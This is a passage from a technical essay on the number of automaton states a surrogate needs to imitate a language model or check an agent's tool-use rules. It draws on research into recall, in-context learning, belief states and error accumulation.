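If a model fails to recall something, its state isn't necessarily too small. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, compared very small models that all had 1,024 numbers in their state. With 32 pairs to recall, adding a short convolution raised the accuracy of Gated DeltaNet from 52% to 98% and that of a Mamba-2 model from 15% to 59%, without adding to the recurrent state.

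In a second task, models had to recall one of only four pairs after a long stretch of distracting tokens. One model was right 2% of the time, which is chance level. When Boesch and Wee gradually increased the distance between the pairs and the question during training, the same architecture reached 100%. This method succeeded in seven of ten training runs, compared with one of ten without it. A failed recall test therefore doesn't justify leaving the facts in question out of a surrogate, because better training could make the next version of the model recall them.

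### Hybrid models

Hybrid models combine state-space layers with attention layers to get good recall with less memory. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, study tasks that need both kinds of layer. In selective copying, for example, the model has to output a token from some distance back. The most recent number in the text gives that distance, and the number may itself be far back.

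A pure state-space model has to store the whole passage that might contain the answer, because the distance isn't available in advance. Its state therefore grows in proportion to the passage's length. In a transformer with limited attention windows, the windows added up over all layers must reach back to the number. In a hybrid, the state-space layer carries the number forward and attention then finds the right token nearby. Cooper and colleagues prove that a small hybrid can do this with memory that grows more slowly than the text.

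In their experiments, hybrids matched or beat pure models with up to six times as many parameters. After training on short sequences, the hybrids were also about 10 percentage points more accurate than transformers on long ones. On inputs unlike the training data, they sometimes beat both kinds of pure model by more than 15 points.

These savings do little for a surrogate. A 100-token passage that might contain the answer can still take about 10^470 forms, and the surrogate has to distinguish them. Many hybrids also keep some layers with unlimited attention. Jamba, for example, has about one such layer for every seven Mamba layers, according to Zhou. This cuts the stored text representations to about an eighth of those in a transformer of the same depth, but they still grow with every token, so the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the text.

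### How much one part of a text says about the next

Ordinary writing rarely requires exact copying, but the beginning of a text still affects what comes much later, for instance through its characters, topic and style. A small machine may therefore be unable to generate such writing. Mutual information measures this dependence in bits, as how much knowing one part of the text reduces uncertainty about the other.

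In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) estimated mutual information in books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia articles. They split each text in two and used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to calculate the probability of the second part with and without the first part as context. The average difference between the logarithms of these probabilities estimates the mutual information between the two parts. As a check, they also compared pairs of parts from the same text with pairs from different texts.

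With both methods, the mutual information grew in proportion to L^β, where L is the text length. For unequal splits, β was between 0.62 and 0.83, so doubling the length multiplied the mutual information by about 1.5 to 1.8. Earlier estimates of β ranged from 0.5, based on sequences of at most 100 characters, to 0.95, based on compression programs. Chen and colleagues think their own values are too low, because even a large model uses distant context imperfectly.

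Everything a model carries from the first part of a text to the second has to pass through its stored state. To capture all the information the two parts share, that state must therefore grow at least as fast as L^β, where L is the length of the text. This requirement is called the L²M condition. A transformer meets it automatically because it stores something for every token, while a state-space model of fixed size eventually fails it as texts get longer.

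Chen and colleagues compared GPT-2 transformers with Mamba models on 4,096-token sequences from books. A 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 130-million-parameter Mamba performed about equally well early in the text, but GPT-2 did better later. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 started out behind a 790-million-parameter Mamba but had caught up by the end.

Based on the fitted curves, the first and second parts of a 1,000-token text share roughly 700 bits of information, so a surrogate machine for text generation needs around 10^210 states to capture all of it. A machine with a billion states can carry only 30 bits from the first part to the second, so its predictions for the second part lose at least 670 bits in total. These figures are for human writing, and they apply to a language model only to the extent that its texts have the same long-range structure.

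Correlations between distant words do not prove that a surrogate must be large. If every token in a text repeats the one before it, the first and last tokens always match, however far apart. Yet the two halves of the text share only one token's worth of information, and a machine with about one state per vocabulary item can generate it. Chen and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should measure the information that whole passages share rather than the correlation between pairs of tokens.

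### Outputs that no prompt can produce

Transformers store more as the text gets longer, but their recall is also limited. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only V^m prompts of m tokens, so greedy decoding can produce at most V^m different outputs from them. For most texts longer than m tokens, there is therefore no m-token prompt that produces them.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., ICML 2026) proves a more general limit. The prompt can be any m vectors, not only those that represent tokens. If each vector has d numbers and the model can distinguish k values of each, there are at most k^(dm) distinguishable prompts. The longest length at which greedy decoding can reach every text therefore grows at most in proportion to m. Beyond that length, each additional token divides the upper bound on the fraction of texts that are reachable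 by the size of the vocabulary. Sampling doesn't remove the limit, because a text that greedy decoding cannot produce from a given prompt has a probability of at most 50% under sampling.

The researchers tested this on models with 160 million to 3 billion parameters. They kept each model fixed and adjusted one to five input vectors to try to make it produce a chosen text. This almost always worked up to a certain text length, then quickly stopped working as texts got longer. That length grew in proportion to the number of vectors, as predicted, and was greater for book passages than for random tokens. The simplest version of the theoretical limit was about 8 to 20 times too high, depending on the model. A version that accounted for which vectors the models actually use was about 5 to 11 times too high.

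Meyer and colleagues also prove, under a stronger assumption about precision, that a transformer can produce only finitely many different texts, even from prompts of any length. This fits the earlier result that every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent finite automaton, since the copying bound applies to any such automaton. As evidence, Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy dropped sharply at some length beyond 50.

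That drop probably occurred because the models had trained only on short strings, not because they had reached the theorem's limit. Even if each of 512 numbers in a vector could take only two values, that limit would be more than 10^150 tokens, far beyond the lengths in the experiment. In the experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, changing the position encoding was enough to extend copying from 50 letters to 1,000. An engineer therefore cannot use the drop as a permanent cap on how much text a surrogate must store.

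## Learning a rule from the prompt

A prompt can give a model a rule to follow as well as text to repeat. It may list the actions an agent can take, or show examples from which the model has to infer a pattern. The model then follows the rule in the rest of its output without changing its weights. This is in-context learning, and it is harder to abstract than any single task because the surrogate has to store which rule the prompt set. It therefore needs states for every rule that a prompt could teach, while a surrogate for a model with one fixed rule needs only the states for that rule.

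### Forty tools

Suppose an agent has 40 tools, and the prompt marks each one as allowed or forbidden. There are 2^40 possible policies, or about 1.1 × 10^12. Any two policies differ on at least one tool, and a call to that tool violates one policy but not the other. A machine that reads the prompt and then checks the agent's calls must therefore be in a different state for each policy after reading the prompt, so it needs at least 2^40 states. Listing them at five bytes each would take 5.5 terabytes, and each additional tool would double the number of states. If the policy is fixed in advance, two states are enough, one for "no violation so far" and one for "violation".

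A short program can do the same job by storing 40 bits, one per tool, and looking up the right bit at each call. Each additional tool needs one more bit. A checker can use this structure to check one tool at a time, as in the earlier example with 100 recipients. The machine for one tool needs four states (not yet marked, allowed, forbidden, violated), so 40 such machines have 160 states.

This works because the policy treats each tool separately. The agent's choice of one tool may depend on which others are allowed, and in that case the 40 small machines can still check its calls but not predict them.

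Even a simple program can require a much larger number of states. He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, trained a small controller with a separate memory to reverse strings up to five symbols long. When they gave it a larger memory, it reversed a string of a million symbols without error. An automaton that could reverse every string of that length would need at least 2^1,000,000 states, even with an alphabet of only two symbols.

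### Inferring an automaton from examples

In the tool example, the prompt states the rule. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder case in which the model has to work out the rule. In its benchmark, RegBench, each prompt contains strings from one randomly generated automaton, and the model has to predict which symbols can come next.

The automata have 4 to 12 states and use 4 to 18 symbols. In each state, one to four symbols are possible, all equally likely, and each leads to a different state. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings of up to 50 symbols each, with an average total of about 382 symbols. The test automata do not occur in training, so a model cannot have memorized them.

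By a rough count, the 12-state automata alone produce more than 10^80 different languages. Each language needs at most 13 states, including one for illegal strings, but a surrogate that could learn all of them perfectly would need more than 10^80 states.

Akyürek and colleagues trained ten architectures on up to 40,000 prompts: a transformer, two variants whose attention takes less compute, four recurrent models including Mamba and an LSTM, and three models based on convolutions. They also tested two classical methods. An n-gram model counts which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the most recent ones in the prompt, while the Baum–Welch algorithm estimates the automaton.

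The transformers clearly did best. Most of the other architectures did worse than both classical methods unless they had a very large training set. Recall alone doesn't explain the difference, because nine of the ten architectures learned to look up a value by its key after 5,000 training examples. Every architecture did poorly on RegBench with a single layer, and only the transformers kept improving with more layers.

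### n-gram heads

To see how the transformers did this, Akyürek and colleagues looked at the attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights. In an eight-layer model with one head per layer, they found a lookup much like the one transformers use for copying. The heads in layers 2 and 3 together gave each position information about the two symbols before it, and the head in layer 5 attended to every symbol that had followed an earlier occurrence of the two most recent symbols in the prompt.

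The researchers call this an n-gram head. It estimates how likely each continuation is by collecting all earlier ones instead of following one particular text. It did not single out symbols that the automaton had produced from its current state, which one might expect it to do if the model had reconstructed the automaton.

The predictions fit this explanation. The researchers compared a 12-layer transformer with several other predictors, using the total variation distance, which is half the ℓ1 distance and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

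| Predictor | Average distance from the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| Learned combination of 1-, 2- and 3-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.31 |
| The true automaton | 0.36 |

The obvious surrogate, the automaton that produced the examples, is therefore the worst of the four. A counting method is closer to the model, though an average distance of 0.16 at every symbol is still large. It also needs a lot of memory, because a machine that records which of the 5,832 possible triples of 18 symbols have occurred in the prompt needs a separate state for each possible set of them. As with the 40 tools, the list of states is long even though the program is short.

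These figures come from small models trained on 2,500 artificial prompts, but n-gram lookup also seems to help models predict ordinary text. Building n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 6.7%.

### Differences between current models

How well a model learns from its prompt depends on how it was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard 12-layer transformer with two designs that reuse layers. A looped model applies the same two layers six times, and a grown model starts with few layers and duplicates some of them during training. Both made more accurate predictions than the standard model on unseen RegBench automata. Their advantage appeared after about 15 symbols and was greatest around the fourth string. The looped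 model was twice as wide as the others, so its result is not purely an effect of looping.

Training can also move a rule from the prompt into the weights. In another experiment, Kapl and colleagues trained models to label images after seeing labeled examples. Each kind of image always had the same label, so a model could either use the examples or memorize the labels. The models' ability to learn from the examples rose early in training, then gradually declined as memorization improved. A memorized rule is easier to abstract because the surrogate needs states only for that rule. Two versions of a model saved during the same training run may therefore need surrogates of very different sizes.

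*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters on languages defined by artificial grammars. One of the grammars produces about 34 billion strings and has no recursion, so a finite automaton can recognize its language. A model did well if it gave correct strings a higher probability than incorrect ones, including incorrect strings made by changing only a few symbols.

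When the researchers fine-tuned the models' weights on example strings, all the models learned about equally well. When the same strings were in the prompt instead, results varied widely. Larger models did better, and performance also depended on which tokens stood for the language's symbols. An automaton doesn't change when someone renames its symbols. A surrogate for learning from the prompt is therefore faithful only for the tokens on which somebody has tested it, much as the surrogates for tracking variables depended on the wording.

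### Beliefs about a hidden state

Learning from examples causes another problem, even when the rule is known. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states an observer cannot see and has to infer from the symbols the chain emits.

Suppose a source has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. It then prints the letter of its new state with probability 80% and each of the other two letters with probability 10%. An observer who starts with no information about the state and sees "A" gives state A a probability of 80%. After a second "A" the probability is 95.6%, after a third 98.0%, and after a fourth 98.4%. With each further "A" it rises towards a limit of about 98.43% but never reaches it.

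A belief state is the full list of these probabilities, one for each hidden state. In this example, a run of A's alone leads the observer through infinitely many belief states, and each implies slightly different probabilities for the next letter. A machine that predicts the source exactly therefore needs infinitely many states, although the source has only three. (An engineer can round the beliefs to finitely many values, which introduces a small error at each step.)

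Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule for updating beliefs. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and the observer sees symbol x, the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The 1 stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

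Some sources lead an observer to only a few beliefs. If a source endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, the observer always knows its position after at most three symbols and has no more than seven possible beliefs. The number of possible beliefs can grow without limit when the symbols never settle which state the source is in.

Verification can sometimes avoid the infinite list, because producing a text takes fewer states than predicting it. Suppose the probability that the source breaks a rule within the next 100 letters is 1% from state A, 2% from B and 4% from C. An observer who assigns 80% probability to A, 10% to B and 10% to C should expect a violation with probability 0.8% + 0.2% + 0.4% = 1.4%. Every belief gives a weighted average of the same three numbers, so the risk cannot exceed 4%, and a checker has to analyze only the three starting states. This result applies to a language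 model only to the extent that the model's own output behaves like the source.

### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent these beliefs. They trained one on text from a source with three hidden states and three symbols. The possible beliefs about the source's hidden state, drawn as points in a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers then examined the residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this model) that a transformer holds at each position and that every layer adds to. A linear map from these numbers to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. As a control, they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, and the fractal disappeared.

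A second source had 36 possible beliefs, many of which implied the same probabilities for the next symbol. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently, but only across all its layers taken together. A surrogate that merges prompts because they lead to the same next token could therefore merge states that the model represents differently and that lead to different later outputs.

These transformers had trained on the source itself. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary language models form such beliefs from the prompt alone. They gave six open models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families sequences of 20,000 letters, with no instructions. The sequences came from 40 sources, 30 of them newly designed. Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled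 off.

After that point, a linear map could read the correct beliefs from the models' activations. Its best R², where 1 is a perfect fit, was between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of model and source. The researchers also replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The models' predictions shifted to those the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

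The models' outputs were less impressive than their activations. For a typical source, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted about as accurately as a method that uses only the last three to five letters. The alphabet has three letters, so a table for the last four has only 81 rows and would be a very compact surrogate for one source. But the table could match the model's accuracy and still make different errors, and each new source needs a new table.

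Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, so their results may not extend to other sources. They also leave open whether the extra information in the activations influences anything beyond the next token. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full set of beliefs to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could represent it only in compressed form.

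### Beliefs about several agents

If a text comes from several agents that react to each other, an observer has to keep a belief about each of them. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that these beliefs stay separate if they start out uncorrelated and the observer sees every action. The observer can then update each belief on its own, without listing all the combinations.

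The saving is the same as in the tool example. A joint belief about 40 things with two possible states each needs 2^40 − 1 numbers, a probability for every combination except the last, which follows from the others. Separate beliefs need 40 numbers. The count grows exponentially with the number of agents for a joint belief and linearly for separate beliefs.

Transformers trained on such interactions used the more compact representation. In one experiment with two agents, a linear map recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992, and the two beliefs occupied separate parts of the residual stream. Replacing one belief while leaving the other unchanged moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to those the new belief implies, although steering was harder for some other pairs of agents.

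Separate beliefs are not enough when the record leaves out details, an omission Ehrlich and colleagues call coarse-graining. Suppose a log records that an agent tried the browser and the calendar and that at least one call failed because the tool was forbidden, but doesn't identify which. The reader knows that the two tools are not both allowed. Separate probabilities for each tool cannot express this, so the belief has to cover combinations of the two. An engineer who wants to check tools or agents one at a time therefore needs logs that name each one.

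### How much a replacement for the prompt must store

A surrogate replaces the prompt with a state. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, prove how much such a state must store. Let D be the variable content of the prompt, Y the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and S the state that replaces the prompt. Then

total error ≥ I(Y; D) − I(S; D)

The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and the replacement's, in bits, averaged over prompts and summed over the questions. The mutual information I(Y; D) is how much information the answers give about the prompt, and I(S; D) is how much the state stores about it. For the error to be at most ε bits, the state must store at least I(Y; D) − ε bits about the prompt. The bound applies whether the state is a summary, fine-tuned weights or the state of an automaton.

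Suppose each of the 40 tools is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and the model answers correctly when asked about each one. Its answers reveal 40 bits. An automaton with a billion states stores at most 30 bits, so its total error is at least 10 bits, or a quarter of a bit per tool on average.

If the model is right only 90% of the time, its answers reveal 0.53 bits per tool, as with the recipients earlier, so the bound excludes only automata with fewer than about 2.5 million states. Even that many states may not be enough. Repeating each question would reveal the marks more reliably and raise the bound back towards 40 bits.

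Chlon and Huang tested the bound on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their prompts listed four facts, each with one of eight possible words, so there were 4,096 prompts and each contained 12 bits. GPT-2's answers revealed only 5.14 of those bits. The researchers then replaced the full list with shorter prompts that stored between 0 and 12 bits. Every replacement that stored less than 5.14 bits had at least the predicted error. A replacement that stored nothing had an error of 5.18 bits even when read in the best possible way, which was almost exactly the predicted amount.

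An engineer can estimate how much information the answers give about the prompt by varying the prompt and comparing how likely each answer is under each version. With M versions, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ M bits, so showing directly that a state needs 40 bits would take at least 2^40 prompts. If the marks for the tools are independent, the engineer can instead measure each tool separately and add the results.

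### Prompts with the same effect

"Never use the browser" and "The browser is off limits" should have the same effect, so a surrogate needs only one state for both. The size of the surrogate therefore depends mainly on how many different rules a model adopts, rather than on how many different prompts there are, and there are reasons to think the number of rules could be small.

Less than half of the information in the prompt reached GPT-2's answers. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a prompt as selecting a task that the model learned in training, and proves that examples reduce ambiguity about the task exponentially. If the model learned only a few thousand such tasks, a surrogate could list them. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies models that encode the task from the prompt in a single vector, and finds that models trained to do so handle faulty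 examples better. But that vector can still take a huge number of values.

Other results suggest that the number is large. The 2^40 in the tool example counts policies rather than prompts, so no two of them have the same effect. RegBench tests models on automata that were not in their training data, and the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models adapted to newly invented sources. So at least some models can do more than select from a list of familiar tasks.

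A small machine may not be enough even when there are few rules to learn. Suppose a prompt can teach only two rules, and each example is nine times as likely under one rule as under the other. An ideal learner's confidence depends on how many more examples favor the first rule than the second. This difference has no upper limit, so an exact machine would have to count without limit, as with the unused approvals. A machine that stops counting at a lead of five, where the learner is 99.998% sure, needs only 11 states, but it can go wrong if many later examples favor the other rule.

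How much a company has to check depends on who writes the prompt. A company that offers its agent with 12 fixed tool policies can check 12 small machines, one per policy. If users can set the marks themselves, checking only the most common policies isn't enough, because someone who wants to cause a violation can pick any of the 2^40. The company then has to check each tool separately, which still requires evidence that the agent respects the mark for one tool whatever the other 39 marks are.

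## Errors that add up over long outputs

A surrogate can be small and almost exactly right about each next token, yet drift away from the model as the output gets longer. This differs from copying text or learning rules, where the surrogate was too large from the start. *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) calculates how much memory prevents the drift. The amount depends on whether the surrogate only has to predict future output or has to generate it.

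### An alarm with two regimes

In the main example, some equipment switches between two regimes, and an observer sees only whether an alarm sounds at each step. The alarm sounds in 10% of steps in the quiet regime and 90% in the busy one. The regime has a 20% chance of changing at each step.

The observer's belief is the probability that the equipment will be busy at the next step. Suppose it is 70%. The chance of at least one alarm in the next three steps is 98.5% if the equipment is busy and 51.6% if it is quiet, so the observer should expect an alarm with probability 0.7 × 98.5% + 0.3 × 51.6% = 84.4%.

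A finite machine has to round the belief. If it stores 72% instead of 70%, its answer is 85.3%. As in the earlier example with three hidden states, every answer is a weighted average, so an error of two percentage points in the belief changes the answer by at most two points, however far ahead the machine has to predict.

### Why rounding errors fade

The machine rounds its belief after every step, but the rounding errors don't build up, because each new observation shrinks the earlier ones. If the alarm sounds, a belief of 70% becomes 77.3% and a belief of 72% becomes 77.5%, so the gap falls from 2 points to about 0.2. If the alarm stays silent, the gap falls to about 1 point.

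Feng and Meng measure the gap as a difference in log-odds. In this example, each observation multiplies the gap by at most 0.6, and rounding then adds at most some amount η:

e_{t+1} ≤ 0.6 e_t + η

The error therefore never exceeds η / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5η. To answer every question to within a relative error of about ε, the machine needs a number of states roughly proportional to 1/ε, or on the order of log(1/ε) bits, at any horizon. For ε = 0.1, 29 states are enough.

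The same method works for any hidden Markov model in which every hidden state can follow every other. But with m hidden states, the resulting machine can need on the order of (1/ε)^(m−1) states, so it is compact only when m is small.

*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) proves a related result for a predictor that uses only the most recent observations. Under the paper's assumptions, each additional observation multiplies one part of the error bound by a constant factor. If that factor is 0.6, the last 11 observations are enough for an error of 1%, provided the predictor represents them finely enough.

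A surrogate's errors don't fade if the source model never overwrites the information they affect. For example, if the model will repeat a key from its prompt, a surrogate that stores one digit of the key wrongly will still have that digit wrong when the model prints the key.

Both cases occur in agents' permission logs, which Guo and Guo (2026) study in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*. In their logs, sources of different ranks grant and withdraw permissions, and a lower-ranked source cannot override a higher-ranked one. If a program misreads a line, the mistake usually disappears with the next event that takes effect for the same permission. But if it misreads the rank of a line that the rule should block, the mistake can persist.

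How a system updates its state can matter more than how well it reads each line. In one experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-14B interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 log lines correctly when shown them one at a time. When it had to maintain its own ledger of permissions, its answers were no better than chance after 256 events, because it had dropped entries that seemed inactive and never restored them. When a fixed rule updated the state from the line-by-line interpretations and the model read only the result, its accuracy at that length was 80%. If temporary permissions have a maximum duration, the size of that state depends on the number of permissions, not the length of the log.

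### Why errors in generated text add up

A generator has to produce the alarms itself. At each step, it samples whether the alarm sounds, using a probability computed from its stored belief, then updates the belief from its own output. The error in the belief stays small, as before, but it makes the sampling distribution slightly wrong at every step, and the errors in these distributions add up over the whole sequence.

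The chain rule for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence makes this exact:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ E[D(p_t ‖ q_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T

P is the source's distribution over complete sequences of length T, and Q is the generator's. p_t and q_t are their distributions for the next symbol after any given beginning. E averages over beginnings that the source produces. No term is negative, so a later step cannot cancel an earlier error.

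If a generator's state depends only on its starting state and its output so far, a generator with K states has at most K next-symbol distributions. The alarm source produces infinitely many possible beliefs, each with its own probability of an alarm, so any fixed set of K distributions leaves some average error per step. The total error therefore grows in proportion to the output length T. Keeping it below ε requires on the order of log(T/ε) bits of memory.

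Feng and Meng calculated state counts for ε = 0.1:

| Task | States needed, at least | States that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer any question about the future | 6 | 29 |
| Generate 100 steps, every sequence's probability within about 10% | 6 | 257 |
| Generate 10,000 steps, every sequence's probability within about 10% | 11 | 3,139 |
| Generate 10,000 steps, total KL divergence at most 0.1 | 11 | 183 |

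The last task needs fewer states because a small error in a probability enters the KL divergence squared.

A model checker can easily handle 3,139 states, so an engineer who knows the maximum output length can prevent the drift for a source this simple. Adjusting the machine to one test sequence is not enough. The error of a generator with 17 belief values grew steadily on the sequence in which the alarm always sounds. Adding two values, chosen to match the beliefs that constant observations lead to, stopped the growth on that sequence. But averaged over all sequences, the total error of any fixed set of values still grows with length.

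### Private randomness and a budget per token

A generator can avoid the extra memory by choosing a regime at random once, according to its belief, and then simulating the equipment. It switches regimes with 20% probability at each step and sounds the alarm at the current regime's rate. Because it uses the rounded belief only once, its error doesn't grow. For ε = 0.1, 31 states (29 for observing and two for simulating) are enough for outputs of any length.

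Feng and Meng call this a private state, because an observer can't tell from the alarms alone which regime the generator is in. The result is an ordinary Markov chain with hidden states, which is well suited to model checking. But the engineer has to know the regimes and their probabilities, and these aren't listed in a language model's weights.

Private randomness also can't replace information that the output depends on. *k-Contextuality as a Heuristic for Memory Separations in Learning* (Teo, Tomesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of translating "That bat is black" into Spanish. The right word for "bat" is "murciélago" after a sentence about a zoo and "bate" after one about baseball. A machine that can be in the same hidden state after both sentences will sometimes choose the wrong word, however it randomizes its choice. Teo and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind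 for machines with hidden states.

Allowing an error of *a* per token, instead of ε in total, also avoids the growth in memory. The number of states then depends on *a* but not on the length. Perplexity is likewise based on an average over tokens, so a small surrogate can keep a good perplexity at every length while its total error, up to *aT*, keeps growing.

### A small student of a language model

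The lower bound doesn't require a hidden Markov source. It also applies when a recurrent or state-space model, the student, learns to imitate a language model, the teacher. If the prompt and the output so far determine the student's state, and it has at most K states, then for any given prompt

D(P ‖ Q) ≥ 2 Σ D_K(t), summed over all output tokens

D_K(t) is the average squared total variation distance from the teacher's next-token distribution at step t to the nearest of K distributions. These K are chosen to best cover the teacher's possible next-token distributions at that step.

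Suppose there are only two tokens and the teacher's probability for the first depends on the text so far and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. K states can represent only K values of this probability, and the best choice of values leaves an average squared error of 1/(12K²). The total divergence over 10,000 tokens is then at least 10,000/(6K²), so keeping it below 0.1 requires at least 130 states.

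A real teacher's predictions can vary in many independent ways. If d is the effective number of these ways, and D_K(t) averages at least cK^(−2/d), the student needs at least (d/2) log₂(2cT/ε) bits. With c = 1/12, as in the two-token example, and d = 100, the bound is 701 bits, or about 10^211 states. Even a budget of 0.01 per token would require 203 bits. The value of d for real language models is an open empirical question. The lower bound on D_K(t) cannot hold for arbitrarily large K, because a teacher with finite precision and bounded memory has only finitely many next-token distributions.

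The bound is an obstacle for a surrogate whose states a checker has to list, but not for a student with megabytes of memory. K must cover everything the student carries from one token to the next, including any attention cache.

An engineer can measure the total divergence by generating texts with the teacher, feeding them to the student and adding up the differences between the two models' next-token distributions. Human-written texts give a different quantity, because the chain rule averages over texts that the teacher produces.

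### Ten thousand tokens

Even errors that engineers consider negligible become large over long outputs. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) compressed the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 to an average of 5.59 bits per parameter. If the random choices of the compressed and original models were coordinated as well as possible, the two would pick the same token 99.4% of the time, and the KL divergence between them was 0.004 per token. Helcig and colleagues treat models that agree at least 99% of the time as practically indistinguishable.

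If these averages also hold along the original model's outputs and disagreements are independent, the two models would first pick different tokens after about 167 tokens on average, and the chance of agreeing on all 10,000 tokens would be about 7 × 10^-27. Most of the differences may be harmless, since two different texts can both follow a rule.

But the error bound for the complete text is useless. The total divergence is 10,000 × 0.004 = 40, so by Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two models by at most √(40/2), or about 4.5. Probabilities never differ by more than 1, so this bound excludes nothing. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.01 in this way, the divergence would have to be 2 × 10^-8 per token, which is 200,000 times smaller.

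A surrogate with an error of this size can easily underestimate rare violations. Suppose the original model has a one-in-ten-million chance per token of starting an unapproved "send", or about one violation in 1,000 outputs of 10,000 tokens. A surrogate that gives these violations only a tenth of their true probability adds about 1.4 × 10^-7 to the divergence per token. The 0.004 that Helcig and colleagues measured is nearly 30,000 times larger. Their measurements also include only the original model's ten most likely tokens, so they would usually miss such a violation completely.

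Averages can also hide errors at important decisions. If an agent makes five tool calls in 10,000 tokens, a surrogate that gets only the five deciding tokens wrong still agrees with the agent on 99.95% of tokens. Errors do cluster in practice. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions compressed to three bits per parameter. They differed most at tokens that often opened a new line of reasoning or expressed hesitation, and hardly at all at tokens that carried out a step.

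### Drift in language models

Language models drift in a similar way when they imitate human writing. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, in models with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. On human text, the models' average prediction error stayed constant or fell slightly as the text went on. When the models generated their own text, up to 1,024 tokens long, their entropy kept rising. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported this rise for GPT-2 and an older LSTM.

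Larger models drifted about as fast as smaller ones on stories and Wikipedia articles, though they did better on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model eventually writes something that was rare in its training data and then has to continue from unfamiliar text. A surrogate built from an agent's logs could fail the same way when it reaches a situation that occurs only once in the logs.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, lowered the entropy but made the models worse at predicting human text. In the largest models, the entropy became too low. Someone building a surrogate could similarly keep it from wandering by removing unlikely continuations, but this might also remove a rare violation.

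### Rate limits

Some rules need a lot of memory because the machine has to keep a simple number up to date. Suppose a machine counts how many of an agent's last n actions were emails. The count is between 0 and n, so storing it takes about log₂ n bits, or seven bits for n = 100. But when a new action enters the window, the oldest one leaves, and to update the count the machine needs a record of whether the oldest one was an email.

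If 1 stands for an email and 0 for any other action, the windows 1100 and 0110, written with the oldest action first, both contain two emails. After two more actions that are not emails, the windows become 0000 and 1000, so their counts differ. Any two different windows can be separated this way, by adding actions that are not emails until everything before their most recent difference has left. Keeping an exact count over a window of n actions therefore requires n bits of memory. For n = 100, that is 2^100 states, or about 10^30.

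The number of states needed also depends on the inputs. If the agent repeated the same n actions forever, the count would never change, and n + 1 states would be enough to count once and stop.

Allowing some error helps less than one might hope. Feng and Meng studied a random sequence in which each symbol weakly resembles the one n = 512 places earlier. Keeping the typical error to 2.5 takes at most 47 bits, but that can still mean almost 10^14 states. Keeping the error below 2.5 for every possible sequence takes at least 102 bits. A security check needs this stricter guarantee if an attacker can influence what the agent does.

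A rate limit is easier to handle than an exact count because nothing after the first violation matters. In *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints*, Feeken and Fränzle (2025) study rules that allow an action at most k times in a system's last l moves. If a machine's states record those moves, the number of states grows exponentially with k and l. To reduce the work, they start with constraints that need only a small machine and use the results to rule out parts of the larger one.

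Suppose an agent may send at most three emails in any 100 consecutive actions. The machine has to store how long ago each of the last three emails was sent, if that still affects what the agent may do. This takes 161,701 states, one for each way to choose 3 positions out of 100 and one for violations. With a limit of ten emails, it takes about 1.7 × 10^13 states.

Checking fewer windows can make the machine much smaller. *Skip-Sliding Window Codes* (2017) gives an example with windows of 40 binary symbols and a threshold of 20 ones. A machine that stores the whole window has 6.2 × 10^11 states. If the rule applies only to windows that start at every twentieth symbol, a machine that reads 20 symbols at a time needs at most 21 states.

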